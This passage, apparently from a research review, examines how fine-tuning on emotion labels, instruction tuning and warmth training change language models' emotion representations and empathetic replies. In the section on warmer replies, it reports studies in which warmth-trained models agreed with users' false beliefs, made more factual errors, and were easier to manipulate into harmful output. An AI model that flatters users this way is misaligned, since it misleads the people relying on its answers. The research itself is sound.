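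The arrangement of emotions is also slightly curved. Choi and Weber trained a classifier for each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them, so emotions that are easier to tell apart are farther apart. In both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the emotions formed a rough V, the shape many psychologists now prefer, with neutral near the point. The layout matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

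In a V, the straight line between delight and terror passes above neutral, through a state that is highly activated but neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so averaging the two emotions would not give a neutral model. But the curve is mild. Measuring distances along it helped when Choi and Weber arranged the emotions on a single line, but hardly at all when they used two or more dimensions. Straight directions such as emotion vectors are therefore a reasonable approximation.

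Choi and Weber also found that activations contain information about doubtful cases. When a model's answer differed from the dataset's label, the activations tended to lie close to the border between the two emotions. The researchers could predict from the distance to the border whether an answer matched the label, with an accuracy of 77.6% for Gemma and 85.7% for Mistral. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been 69.4% and 82.2% accurate, so the improvement was modest. Training on hard labels favors moving these activations away from the border.

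### Pretrained and instruction-tuned models compared

The studies that compare models before and after fine-tuning use "SFT" or "tuning" to mean general instruction tuning, not training on emotion labels. They therefore don't test the method this report examines, but they are the closest available evidence on how stable emotion representations are.

Hollowell made the most detailed comparison, using the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. Hollowell followed the procedure of Sofroniew and colleagues, using the same 171 emotions but 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how strongly the two main directions correlated with people's ratings.

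| Gemma 2 size | Valence, pretrained | Valence, tuned | Arousal, pretrained | Arousal, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | .711 | .764 | .499 | .363 |
| 9 billion | .715 | .777 | .577 | .554 |
| 27 billion | .720 | .772 | .668 | .578 |

At every model size, tuning improved the match with valence (pleasantness) and worsened the match with arousal (activation), by averages of .056 and .083. Neither change reached the .15 minimum that Hollowell had set before collecting the data. That threshold was strict, and a later analysis suggested that both shifts were real but small. The arousal result is sensitive to the choice of layer, however. In the smallest pretrained model, reading the next layer instead raised the correlation from .499 to .656, a bigger change than tuning made.

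Instruction tuning also had almost no effect on how close similar emotions were. Hollowell chose nine pairs of neighbouring emotions in advance and measured the cosine between their vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Tuning raised the cosine by an average of .0024. Tables of the similarities between all 171 emotions were nearly identical before and after tuning, with agreement above .99 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

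Some of this stability may come from the stories themselves, because stories about grief and stories about joy use different words, and any competent model will represent that difference. In a related test, Hollowell split the stories into two halves by topic and tried to match each emotion in one half to the same emotion in the other. Comparing the words in the stories, without using a language model, gave the right match for about 88% of emotions.

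"Regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" were among the emotions that shifted most at all three model sizes. Hollowell tested whether tuning affects self-conscious moral emotions like these more than others, but found no clear difference. The analysis included only seven such emotions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Emotion vectors also can't show every effect of fine-tuning, because each one is an average over 1,200 stories, which hides the differences between stories about the same emotion. If tuning had erased the difference between a mildly angry story and a furious one, the average for "angry" might not have changed. Hollowell's results show that the relations between emotions survived instruction tuning, but they provide little evidence about intensity within an emotion.

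Even if the vectors stay the same, tuning can change how active they are. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant. Just before the model's replies, post-training increased activity along vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced it along "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. Hollowell found at most a weak relationship between these changes and those in Gemma, so post-training doesn't seem to shift emotion activity the same way in all models. Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that each vector kept its meaning, so their comparison can't show whether the directions themselves moved.

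### Whether tuning sharpens emotion

Zhang and Zhong conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sharpens a model's representation of emotion. They trained probes on each model's final layer to sort about 400,000 Reddit-style texts into six emotions and neutral. They tested both the pretrained and tuned models on the text alone, and also tested the tuned models in the chat format, which adds markers showing where the user's message ends and the reply begins.

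| Model | Pretrained, text alone | Tuned, text alone | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 69.1% | 70.4% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.1% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 75.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | 73.5% | 71.7% | 74.0% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 75.5% | 71.5% | 76.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 76.1% | 73.7% | 77.2% |

The two text-only columns give the fairest comparison because only the model differs between them. After tuning, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points in all four Qwen models but fell by 1.8 to 4.1 points in all three LLaMA models. The paper says that tuned models also did better on text alone, but its figures show this only for Qwen.

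In the chat format, the tuned models beat the pretrained ones in all seven cases. This result may matter more in practice, since people use the tuned models in that format. But the format could account for part of the gain, because the pretrained models never received it. It might also explain why the tuned LLaMA models did worse without it, since they were tuned on text containing the chat markers. Alternatively, tuning may have moved some emotional information to earlier layers, where a probe on the final layer can't detect it.

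The labels make the difference between the two families harder to interpret. Another Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, assigned all the labels and also wrote or rewrote many of the texts. Qwen models may therefore have had an advantage in predicting the labels, and Zhang and Zhong acknowledge that this could bias their results. Some labels are also clearly wrong. For instance, the paper gives "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as an example of a sad message.

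Reichman and colleagues also found mixed effects. They asked a language model to rewrite neutral sentences to express different emotions, and used the rewritten sentences to find a direction for each emotion. They then checked whether eight datasets of human-written text produced the same directions and similar distances. Each cell in the table gives the figure for English, then the figure for other languages.

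| Model | Match between directions (1 is best) | Average stretching of distances (1 is best) | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, pretrained | .84 / .84 | .97 / .96 | 47% / 40% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, tuned | .93 / .94 | .78 / 1.01 | 40% / 45% |
| OLMo 2, pretrained | .88 / .83 | 1.46 / 1.35 | 42% / 45% |
| OLMo 2, tuned | .90 / .89 | severe in 47% / 51% of layers | 47% / 45% |

Tuning brought the directions in real and artificial text closer together in both models. But it distorted the distances more in OLMo, and in LLaMA when the text was in English. Probe accuracy rose in two of the four comparisons, fell in one and stayed the same in the other. Stress, another measure of how well distances matched, worsened in LLaMA but improved in OLMo, although one passage of the paper describes OLMo's as worsening.

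Reichman and colleagues calculated this distortion from pairs of texts that express the same emotion, although Hollowell describes it as a distortion of the distances between neighbouring emotions. The result shows that tuned models space out angry texts differently in different kinds of writing. It does not show that tuning moved anger closer to annoyance, which would matter a great deal for emotional nuance.

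The same paper checks the relations between emotions more directly. It ranks the emotions along the three main directions in each model and compares the rankings with those in pretrained LLaMA. The correlations were .73, .82 and .81 for tuned LLaMA, and .75, .86 and .77 for pretrained OLMo, a different model. By this measure, tuning changed the order of the emotions about as much as switching to another model did. The analysis covered far fewer emotions than Hollowell's 171, so a few emotions swapping places could have changed these correlations noticeably.

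Instruction tuning usually preserves the broad arrangement of emotions in a model's representations, while probe accuracy can go up or down depending on the model, the language and the input format. These results don't support a general rule that fine-tuning sharpens emotion representations.

### Why higher probe accuracy can hide a loss

Even a consistent rise in probe accuracy would not show that a model had kept finer distinctions between emotions. Accuracy measures only whether the probe places each text on the correct side of a boundary, however far from the boundary the text lies. Fine-tuning can therefore raise accuracy by removing differences between texts with the same label.

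Suppose that a probe separates angry texts from sad ones by their position on one scale. Angry texts are centred on +1 and sad texts on −1, and the probe answers "anger" for anything above zero. If the texts in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probe's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Now suppose that the variation within each group has two independent sources. Differences in intensity contribute a variance of 0.64, and noise contributes 0.36. The total variance is 1, so $\sigma = 1$ and the probe is right 84% of the time.

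Then fine-tuning makes the model treat all angry texts alike, whether mild or furious, and does the same for sad ones. Only the noise remains, so $\sigma$ falls to 0.6 and the probe's accuracy rises to 95%. The probe improves by 11 points because the model has lost information about intensity. Full neural collapse would be the extreme case.

A fall in accuracy can be just as misleading, since the information may have moved to another layer or taken a form that a simple probe can't detect. An average over many categories can also hide failures in particular ones. Iyer and colleagues point out that their probes sorted comments into all 28 categories at once, so the overall score doesn't show that the models can distinguish fear from nervousness.

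To detect a loss of intensity, researchers would need to look within a single category. Using the strength ratings in BRIGHTER, they could take texts that all have the label "anger" and test whether a probe can predict how strongly readers rated the anger, before and after fine-tuning. They could also test whether the activations still predict which of these texts readers disagreed about.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The probe is trained separately and may rely on patterns that don't affect the model's answers. Steering can help test whether the model uses this information, but researchers should calculate new emotion vectors after fine-tuning, since the old ones may no longer point in the right direction.

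### What emotion labels might do differently

None of the comparisons above fine-tuned a language model on single emotion labels and then examined how its representations had changed. In April 2026, Choi and Weber listed a systematic study of emotion-focused fine-tuning as future work. Omidi and Hansen's plot of their speech model is at most suggestive, because it shows a classifier after training rather than a language model before and after fine-tuning.

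Training on single emotion labels may damage a model's representation of emotion more than instruction tuning does. Instruction tuning covers many kinds of requests, and most words in the answers have little to do with the exact emotion of a text, so the model can improve without changing how it represents annoyance or grief. In single-label training, the whole loss depends on the emotion label. If a mildly irritated comment and a furious one are both labelled "anger", distinguishing between them doesn't help the model predict the label.

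However, a model can learn to give the right label without losing the information about emotion it already represents. Iyer and colleagues' probes recovered some of the GoEmotions labels from unchanged models. Developers could similarly train a new classification head and keep the rest of the model fixed, which would leave the original activations intact. But the probes reached a macro F1 of only about 0.4, so developers who want higher scores have a reason to train the whole model. The risk is probably greatest when they train it for many epochs and keep whichever version names the most emotions correctly, because that score doesn't measure the loss of intensity, mixed feelings or doubt.

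## Whether naming emotions correctly leads to better replies

A model trained on single labels might correctly classify the message "My mother died on Sunday. How do I cancel her phone contract?" as "grief", but that label doesn't determine most of what a chatbot should say in reply.

The chatbot could offer condolences, ask how the person is coping, or go straight to the steps for cancelling the contract. For someone working through a list of phone calls, one sentence of sympathy may be about right, while a whole paragraph may feel intrusive. Some people would rather the chatbot didn't mention their feelings at all. The label is compatible with all of these replies, but also with an insensitive one, such as a cheerful reminder that time heals everything.

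*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a reply may identify the feeling without conveying warmth, or sound warm while misreading the situation. A chatbot makes the first mistake if it answers "You are experiencing grief," and the second if it writes three tender paragraphs that overlook the contract.

*From Encoding to Generation* measures this gap in a small Llama model, using ten emotions from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations about emotional situations. A probe on one of the middle layers identified the emotion in 63.6% of new descriptions, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words. While writing replies, the model also gave emotion-related tokens in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention as other tokens. Yet when replies were matched to emotions by the model's activations, none of the 20 replies to devastated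 users was closest to "devastated", while 17 of the 20 replies to grateful users were closest to "grateful". A good reply needn't share the user's emotion, so that emotion can't simply serve as the target for the reply.

*EmoStance* (Jin, Ge and Tian, 2026) therefore predicts the attitude of the reply separately. It had several language models choose emoji to fit each line of EmpatheticDialogues, then converted these votes into a distribution over groups of related emoji. A small model learned to predict the distribution for the next reply and used its prediction to steer an unchanged language model. The small model predicted the reply's attitude slightly better when trained on the full distribution than on the top choice alone (macro F1 of 0.326 versus 0.307), so keeping only one label loses information about replies as well.

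In 800 blind comparisons with seven other systems, people preferred the EmoStance reply in 62.2% of cases with a clear winner. Its advantage was largest for fitting the specific context (75.9%) and for making the person feel responded to (73.5%). Its leads were smaller for emotional appropriateness (56.0%) and against the same language model without any emotional control (54.4%), and both could be due to chance.

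### Adding emotion labels to a dialogue system

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether emotion labels improve replies. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018), which introduced EmpatheticDialogues, describes training a model to predict a conversation's emotion label while it learns to reply. It reports that several additional ways of using emotion or topic prediction brought little improvement.

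*Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (2022), by contrast, found that its model's replies became worse without two training tasks: tagging each line with an emotion or intention, and predicting the tag of the next reply. But the tags included intentions such as questioning and agreeing, and the second task concerned the reply, so the model learned much more than the user's emotion.

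*Enhancing Empathetic Response Generation by Augmenting LLMs with Small-scale Empathetic Models* (2024) compared two versions of an unchanged ChatGPT. One received only the words indicating the emotion's cause, while the other also received emotion predictions from small models. The version with the predictions won on empathy by 89 to 3, so labels can help a capable model that is also given the emotion's cause.

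The most direct test comes from *ER-EDF* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models that take in speech. A separate classifier predicts the speaker's emotion, and a table of rules turns the prediction into a strategy: calm someone who is angry or afraid, acknowledge sadness, or share joy. An unchanged model then writes the reply.

They tested the parts separately on one model, Audio Flamingo 3. The score below measures how closely the emotional words in a reply match those in a reference reply, and higher is better.

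| Version | IEMOCAP | MELD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for an empathetic reply | −.0224 | .0003 |
| Model fine-tuned to recognise emotion | −.0432 | −.0111 |
| Predicted emotion added to the prompt | −.0225 | −.0005 |
| Strategy rules, no predicted emotion | .0011 | .0254 |
| Strategy rules and predicted emotion | .0122 | .0312 |
| Strategy rules and the dataset's own label | .0070 | .0314 |

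Fine-tuning the model to name emotions lowered the score on both datasets, and telling it the emotion made almost no difference. The strategy rules helped even without a predicted emotion, and adding the prediction helped a little more. Replacing the predictions with the dataset's labels, which count as perfect recognition, brought no clear further gain.

This evidence against label training is suggestive but limited. The reference replies came from another language model, and the score matched people's preferences only about three-quarters of the time. Two other automatic scores for the fine-tuned model each rose on one dataset and fell on the other. People preferred the full system to the plain prompt about 80% of the time across five models, but they didn't judge its parts separately.

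Like the labels, the rules cover the person's emotion but not what the person wants. A chatbot following them would acknowledge the sadness in the message about the phone contract, but the rules include nothing to indicate that the person mainly wants the contract cancelled.

### Keeping the classifier separate

Single-label training makes most sense in this design, where one model names emotions and a separate model writes replies. People can choose an emotion category for a text much faster than they can write a good reply, and large labelled datasets already exist. Anyone can reproduce a classifier's score by running it on the same labelled texts, whereas a score for replies depends on who judges them. Developers can also improve or replace the classifier without changing what the assistant knows or how it writes.

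A separate classifier could send the message about the phone contract to a member of staff who handles bereavements. It could also flag possible distress, or count how many customers are grieving, without writing anything to them. One label per message may be enough for counting, but the classifier's probabilities are better for flagging, because missing a distressed person is usually worse than raising a needless flag.

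Suppose a miss is nine times as costly as a needless flag. If the probability of grief is $p$, the expected cost of staying silent is $9p$ and the expected cost of a flag is $1-p$. The system should therefore raise a flag whenever

$$9p > 1-p, \quad \text{that is, whenever } p > 0.1$$

If the classifier gives curiosity a probability of 0.5, neutral 0.3 and grief 0.2, its single label is "curiosity". A system that uses only this label won't flag the possible grief, as one that uses the probabilities would.

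This works only if the probabilities are about right. For the message about the desk, majority labels cut the probability of sadness from 20% to about 7%, which would be too low to trigger the flag. A separate classifier protects the assistant from the side effects of label training, but the classifier would still benefit from training on the full spread of votes.

### Fine-tuning the assistant on emotion tasks

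Developers who instead fine-tune the assistant itself risk damaging its other abilities. *Both Matter* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training two older models on about 268,000 examples from 88 emotion-related datasets. Many of the tasks were classification, but others involved finding the cause of an emotion or writing a supportive reply.

The table shows their results for LLaMA-2-Chat with 7 billion parameters. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The researchers' own method uses several such sets and a router trained to switch them off for general tasks.

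| Version | Recognising emotion | Emotional replies | General knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.8 | 11.9 | 47.0 | 33.6 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 46.3 | 11.6 | 24.3 | 14.1 |
| LoRA | 74.6 | 19.4 | 36.7 | 31.1 |
| Several added sets with a router | 76.9 | 21.0 | 46.2 | 35.6 |

Fine-tuning all the weights more than doubled the recognition score but didn't raise the score for replies, even though the training data included replies. That score measures only overlap with one reference reply, so it could miss some improvement. The fine-tuning also cut the general knowledge score to 24.3, about what guessing would achieve on this four-option test, and that loss is much harder to attribute to the scoring.

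The damage varied between models and methods. Fine-tuning all the weights of Flan-T5, the other model, lowered its general knowledge score by less than 6 points and raised its score for replies from 12.6 to 20.8. Mixing general examples into the training didn't reliably help, and it lowered LLaMA's reasoning score further, to 3.7. The router prevented nearly all the loss, which is another reason to keep emotion training separate from the rest of the model.

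Zhao and colleagues also tried to test larger versions of both models on EQ-Bench, which asks a model to predict how intensely the characters in a dialogue feel several emotions. The versions trained on other emotion tasks with ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA could no longer follow instructions well enough to give valid answers.

Because the training mixed many tasks, these results can't show how much of the harm came from emotion labels. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compared training on classification tasks, generation tasks and mixtures of the two. Models consistently lost some earlier abilities, but the amount depended on the type of task, the stage of training and the model. These findings are a good reason to check an assistant for such losses after label training, but the size of the loss will vary.

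### Training on warmer or more emotional replies

A developer could train on replies directly, but this has side effects of its own. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used SFT on rewritten replies, not emotion labels, to make five language models warmer. According to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the dataset had 1,617 real conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages. The language model's reply in each pair was rewritten to sound warmer without changing its content.

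The warm models made more mistakes on questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase across all four tests was 7.4 points, but it reached 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. If the person with the phone contract believed that only their mother could cancel it, a warm model would be more likely to agree than the original.

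Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to cause the loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect the same loss from emotion labels, which don't teach a model to sound warm. It does show that developers could easily miss such a problem, because four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

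Results on safety differ between studies. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that warmth training made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful output.

More emotion in the training replies doesn't guarantee better support either. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2025) studied well-meant replies that are too positive for the situation. They sorted these into dismissive ("stop overthinking"), minimising ("everyone goes through this") and unrealistic replies. Their data consist of 745 Reddit posts, each with a highly ranked human reply and one from a small Llama model. About half the posts concern grief or anxiety, and the rest ask for everyday advice.

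In cases involving grief and anxiety, 15.4% of the model's replies were dismissive, compared with 7.0% of human replies. Annotators preferred the human reply in about half of these cases, but they found the model's reply more comforting in 65.8% of everyday cases. A supportive tone may therefore be enough for a minor problem but not for a bereavement.

The exact rates are uncertain. The paper reports that 20.0% of the model's replies on grief and anxiety had none of the three faults, but the shares for the three faults add up to only 48.9%, so almost a third of the replies are unaccounted for. Annotators also agreed much less about these replies (0.31) than about everyday advice (0.88), on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

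Almajed and ALdayel then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on real supportive replies. They used two sets of 1,047 replies, one expressing little or no emotional reaction to the other person's message and the other expressing a moderate or strong reaction. Models trained on the stronger reactions produced more minimising replies, up to 62.1% for Mistral on everyday advice. Models trained on the weaker reactions more often avoided all three faults. Dismissive and unrealistic replies stayed below 5% in every version.

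A possible explanation is that the models learned reassuring phrases more readily than when to use them. However, the comparison is between two kinds of emotional replies, so it doesn't show how either kind differs from the unchanged models' replies.

An automatic classifier also produced these last figures, and it reached a macro F1 of only 0.52 on replies that people had labelled. On average across the categories, it found 72% of the true cases, but only 45% of the labels it assigned were correct. Such a classifier could still be useful as a separate check that holds back doubtful replies for review. It would catch many bad replies to the grieving person but also stop many good ones.

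### EmoLLM

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, train a model to identify the facts of the situation and what the user needs before it replies. The model uses both to infer how the user evaluates the event, infers an emotion from that evaluation, and then chooses a strategy based on all four. For the message about the phone contract, the facts would include the death and the open contract, and the need would be a simple way to close it. The strategy might be one sentence of condolence followed by clear steps. The emotion is still "grief", but the facts and the need are reasons to keep the sympathy short.

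To build EmoLLM, the researchers first trained Qwen3-8B on supportive conversations and on examples of this reasoning written by a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning, in which EmoLLM talked with a simulated user and received rewards for factual reliability, sound reasoning and a predicted improvement in the user's emotional state.

The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in a satisfactory emotional resolution, then a rating from 1 to 5 of how appropriate the empathy was.

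| Version | Emotional conversations | Technical support | Medical advice | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.7 / 3.84 | 77.6 / 3.41 | 89.2 / 3.57 | 83.4 / 3.83 |
| SFT on replies | 87.3 / 4.07 | 81.2 / 3.37 | 90.4 / 3.68 | 82.6 / 3.76 |
| Prompt describing the reasoning steps | 91.0 / 4.10 | 81.0 / 3.58 | 92.3 / 4.01 | 86.0 / 3.82 |
| EmoLLM | 92.1 / 4.92 | 83.2 / 3.71 | 95.3 / 4.59 | 96.2 / 3.95 |

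EmoLLM beat plain SFT on both measures in all four settings, and it beat two more elaborate SFT methods. But the plain SFT model was trained on replies, so these results don't show how EmoLLM compares with a model trained on emotion labels. Prompting the original model to follow the reasoning steps, without any training, gave more appropriate empathy than plain SFT in every setting. In the settings other than peer review, EmoLLM's success rate was just 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points higher than that of the best rival trained with reinforcement learning, and each setting had only 100 test scenarios.

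Language models played the users and judged the conversations in both training and testing, so EmoLLM may have learned partly what such judges like. In the project's own small blind check, people ranked 100 sets of conversations, and EmoLLM came first on average in every setting, with SFT second. This supports the order of the three systems but gives little evidence about the size of the differences or about people who are grieving.

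When Zhang and colleagues removed the structured reasoning but kept the rest of the method, success in emotional conversations fell from 92.1% to 86.4%, below the original model's rate. The structure therefore seems to matter, but they removed all of it at once, so we can't tell how much the emotion-naming step contributes.

The first stage of training also reduced the share of factually correct replies, from 87.5% to 76.1% in medical conversations and from 94.4% to 87.5% in technical support. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 91.9% and 95.4%, probably in part because it rewarded factual reliability directly.

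## Training on intensity, dimensions and appraisals

Developers who want a model to learn more than the category of a feeling can ask annotators for more detail. An annotator who may choose only one emotion for the message "I got the job, but it means moving away while Dad is ill" has to leave out either the good news or the bad. The table shows how one person might annotate the message with a single label and in five more detailed formats.

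| Format | Possible annotation | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | sadness | |
| Several labels | joy, sadness, guilt | mixed feelings |
| Intensity of each emotion, 0 to 100 | joy 45, sadness 60, guilt 50, all others 0 | mixed feelings and the strength of each |
| Valence and arousal, 1 to 9 | valence 4.5, arousal 6.0 | overall strength, and closeness to other feelings |
| Free emotion words | torn, guilty, proud | finer distinctions |
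| Appraisal ratings, 1 to 5 | importance 5, fit with goals 3, certainty 2, control 4, own responsibility 4 | how this person sees the event |

Valence and arousal describe a text's emotion with only two numbers, and a model trained to predict them is penalized less for a near miss than for a large error. They can also separate texts that would share a label. In the worked examples that *NCL-BU at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) gives to language models, a complaint about "horrible" staff has a valence of 1.33 and an arousal of 8.67, while "horrible product" has 2.60 and 5.70. But two numbers can't show that a text expresses both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The message about the job gets a valence close to 5, the neutral point, as would a message about a bus timetable. Anger and fear are also hard to tell apart, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

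The formats also differ in how much work they take to collect. Several labels need little extra work if annotators can tick more than one box, as they could for GoEmotions. Intensity scores need a judgement for every emotion. In *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026) had two people give ten scores to each of 1,177 short phrases, which makes 23,540 judgements for a dataset about 2% the size of GoEmotions. Free-form emotion words can take almost no work to collect when people have already named their feelings in public posts, but someone then has to decide which words mean the same thing.

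Appraisal ratings, which describe how a person evaluates an event, are probably the most expensive to collect. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) paid people £4.20 to describe and annotate an experience of their own, and £1.68 to annotate someone else's. They spent about £9,000 on 1,000 accounts, half of which were also annotated by five other people.

Each format describes one annotator's answer. To record disagreement as well, the builders have to keep every answer, as they do when they train on vote distributions.

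### Rating several emotions at once

Fabozzi and colleagues fine-tuned two Mistral models, with 7 and 24 billion parameters, to write ten scores for each phrase: the intensity of eight emotions, plus valence and arousal. ChatGPT wrote the phrases. The annotators imagined saying each one and rated what they would have felt, and the average of their two scores became the training target. The researchers trained the models on 706 phrases and tested them on 295 others.

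They measured the result with the concordance correlation coefficient. If $x$ stands for the model's scores and $y$ for the annotators', then

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,s_x s_y\,\rho}{(m_x-m_y)^2+s_x^2+s_y^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores, $m$ is a mean and $s$ a standard deviation. Ordinary correlation ignores a model that gets the order of the phrases right but the size of the scores wrong. Suppose the annotators' fear scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and a model always gives exactly half their score. The correlation is a perfect 1, but

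$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\times 10\times 20\times 1}{400+100+400} = 0.44$$

The table gives the larger model's results as percentages, where 100% means perfect agreement. The last column gives its results without training on the quantity in that row. For the emotions, the researchers left one emotion out of training at a time. For valence and arousal, they trained the model only on the eight emotions.

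| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 65.8% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
| Anxiety | 71.1% | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| Fear | 58.0% | 80.5% | 70.6% |
| Sadness | 69.3% | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Disgust | 58.9% | 63.7% | 65.3% |
| Optimism | 83.8% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| Excitement | 78.5% | 84.4% | 81.9% |
| Surprise | 41.6% | 62.3% | 53.7% |
| Valence | 91.3% | 96.6% | 95.2% |
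| Arousal | 49.3% | 73.5% | 67.5% |

Every score rose, and among the emotions, fear and surprise gained the most. A few hundred examples were therefore enough to bring a language model's intensity ratings much closer to these annotators'. The smaller model also improved, but generalised less reliably to emotions it hadn't been trained on and sometimes left them out of its answer.

The last column suggests what the model learned. Averaged over the eight emotions, agreement rose by 13.5 points with full training and by 9.7 points when training left out the emotion being tested. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on learning about each emotion separately. The model may largely have learned how these two people used the scale, including how often they wrote zero. They gave 206 of the 295 test phrases a zero for fear, and the model also became better at recognising such phrases. Learning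 to use a scale as people do is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than learning how people express fear.

These gains don't show that intensity scores are a better target than single labels, because Fabozzi and colleagues didn't train a Mistral model on single labels for the same phrases. For their closest comparison, they took a small RoBERTa model that other developers had trained to assign GoEmotions labels and treated its probabilities as intensities. Agreement was low, such as 8.6% for optimism and 34.1% for sadness, which isn't surprising because the probability that an emotion is present differs from its strength. They also trained RoBERTa models directly on the intensity scores, but these reached only 0.8% for valence, while every language model they tested scored at least 87%. A figure that low looks more like failed training than a limit of small models.

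Fine-tuning the Mistral models still used cross-entropy over the tokens of the written answer. This loss doesn't measure how far a predicted number is from the correct one, so richer labels alone didn't give the model credit for near misses. The researchers accounted for distance only when they compared the versions saved after each epoch and kept the one with the highest concordance.

The averaged targets also hide disagreement. If one annotator rates a phrase 0 for fear and the other rates it 80, the target is 40, the same as if both had chosen 40. In the first case, the model learns a moderate level of fear that neither annotator perceived. More annotators would make the average more stable, but it still wouldn't show whether they agreed.

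### When the task needs less detail

In *CSIRO-LT at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, Chen, Bölücü and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to rate the strength of each emotion also teaches it to detect whether the emotion is present. Using the multilingual data that includes BRIGHTER, they trained one copy of Aya, a multilingual language model with 32 billion parameters, to answer yes or no for each emotion. They trained another copy to rate each emotion from 0 to 3 and counted ratings of 1, 2 and 3 as "yes". The table shows macro F1 out of 100.

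| Language | Trained on yes or no | Trained on intensity, then reduced |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.1 | 68.5 |
| German | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Portuguese | 61.3 | 41.9 |
| Russian | 89.1 | 72.4 |

Direct training scored higher in all four languages, by 1.6 to 19.4 points. Intensity training still raised the correlation with people's intensity ratings from 0.58 to 0.74 in English and from 0.56 to 0.75 in Russian, though only from 0.53 to 0.56 in German. A likely explanation for direct training's advantage is that the yes-or-no task depends entirely on the border between 0 and 1, whereas the intensity task also rewards a model for separating moderate from strong emotion.

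The two copies also differed in learning rate and prompt, and the team balanced the "yes" and "no" examples for direct training but described no such step for intensity. These differences could explain some of the gap. The result still gives developers a good reason to train on the answer they need rather than assume they can recover it from a more detailed one.

An earlier experiment used people's ratings of their own feelings. In *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (2023), Huang, Lam and colleagues asked 1,266 people to rate their mood before and after imagining an upsetting situation. The ratings of ten negative feelings add up to a score between 10 and 50. The team fine-tuned two models on 866 responses from this dataset, called EmotionBench, and tested them on the other 400.

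| | Before the situation | After imagining it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.2 | 25.9 | +11.7 |
| GPT-3.5, original | 25.9 | 24.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 10.6 | 25.2 | +14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 33.0 | 36.5 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 10.3 | 15.0 | +4.7 |

After training, GPT-3.5 reported a calm starting mood and a realistic reaction. The paper describes Llama's improvement as particularly large, but that holds only for the starting mood. After an upsetting situation, Llama's score went from 10.6 points above people's to 10.9 points below. It seems to have learned to give lower scores more than to react as people do. The task also differs from understanding a user, because the model reports how it would feel in the situation.

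### Emotion categories compared with valence and arousal

There is evidence against replacing categories with valence and arousal, even if categories lose so much. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had several language models repeat earlier human rating studies. For a standard set of English words, GPT-4o's average ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. The correlation was similar for valence (0.90) but lower for arousal (0.79). Across all the models, and for both words and pictures, agreement with people was also lowest on arousal.

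The gap between categories and dimensions therefore comes mainly from arousal. Similarly, researchers found that emotion vectors inside Gemma 2 followed people's valence ratings more closely than their arousal ratings. Weak agreement on arousal before training may be a reason to train on it. In Fabozzi and colleagues' experiment, arousal gained 24 points, more than any emotion.

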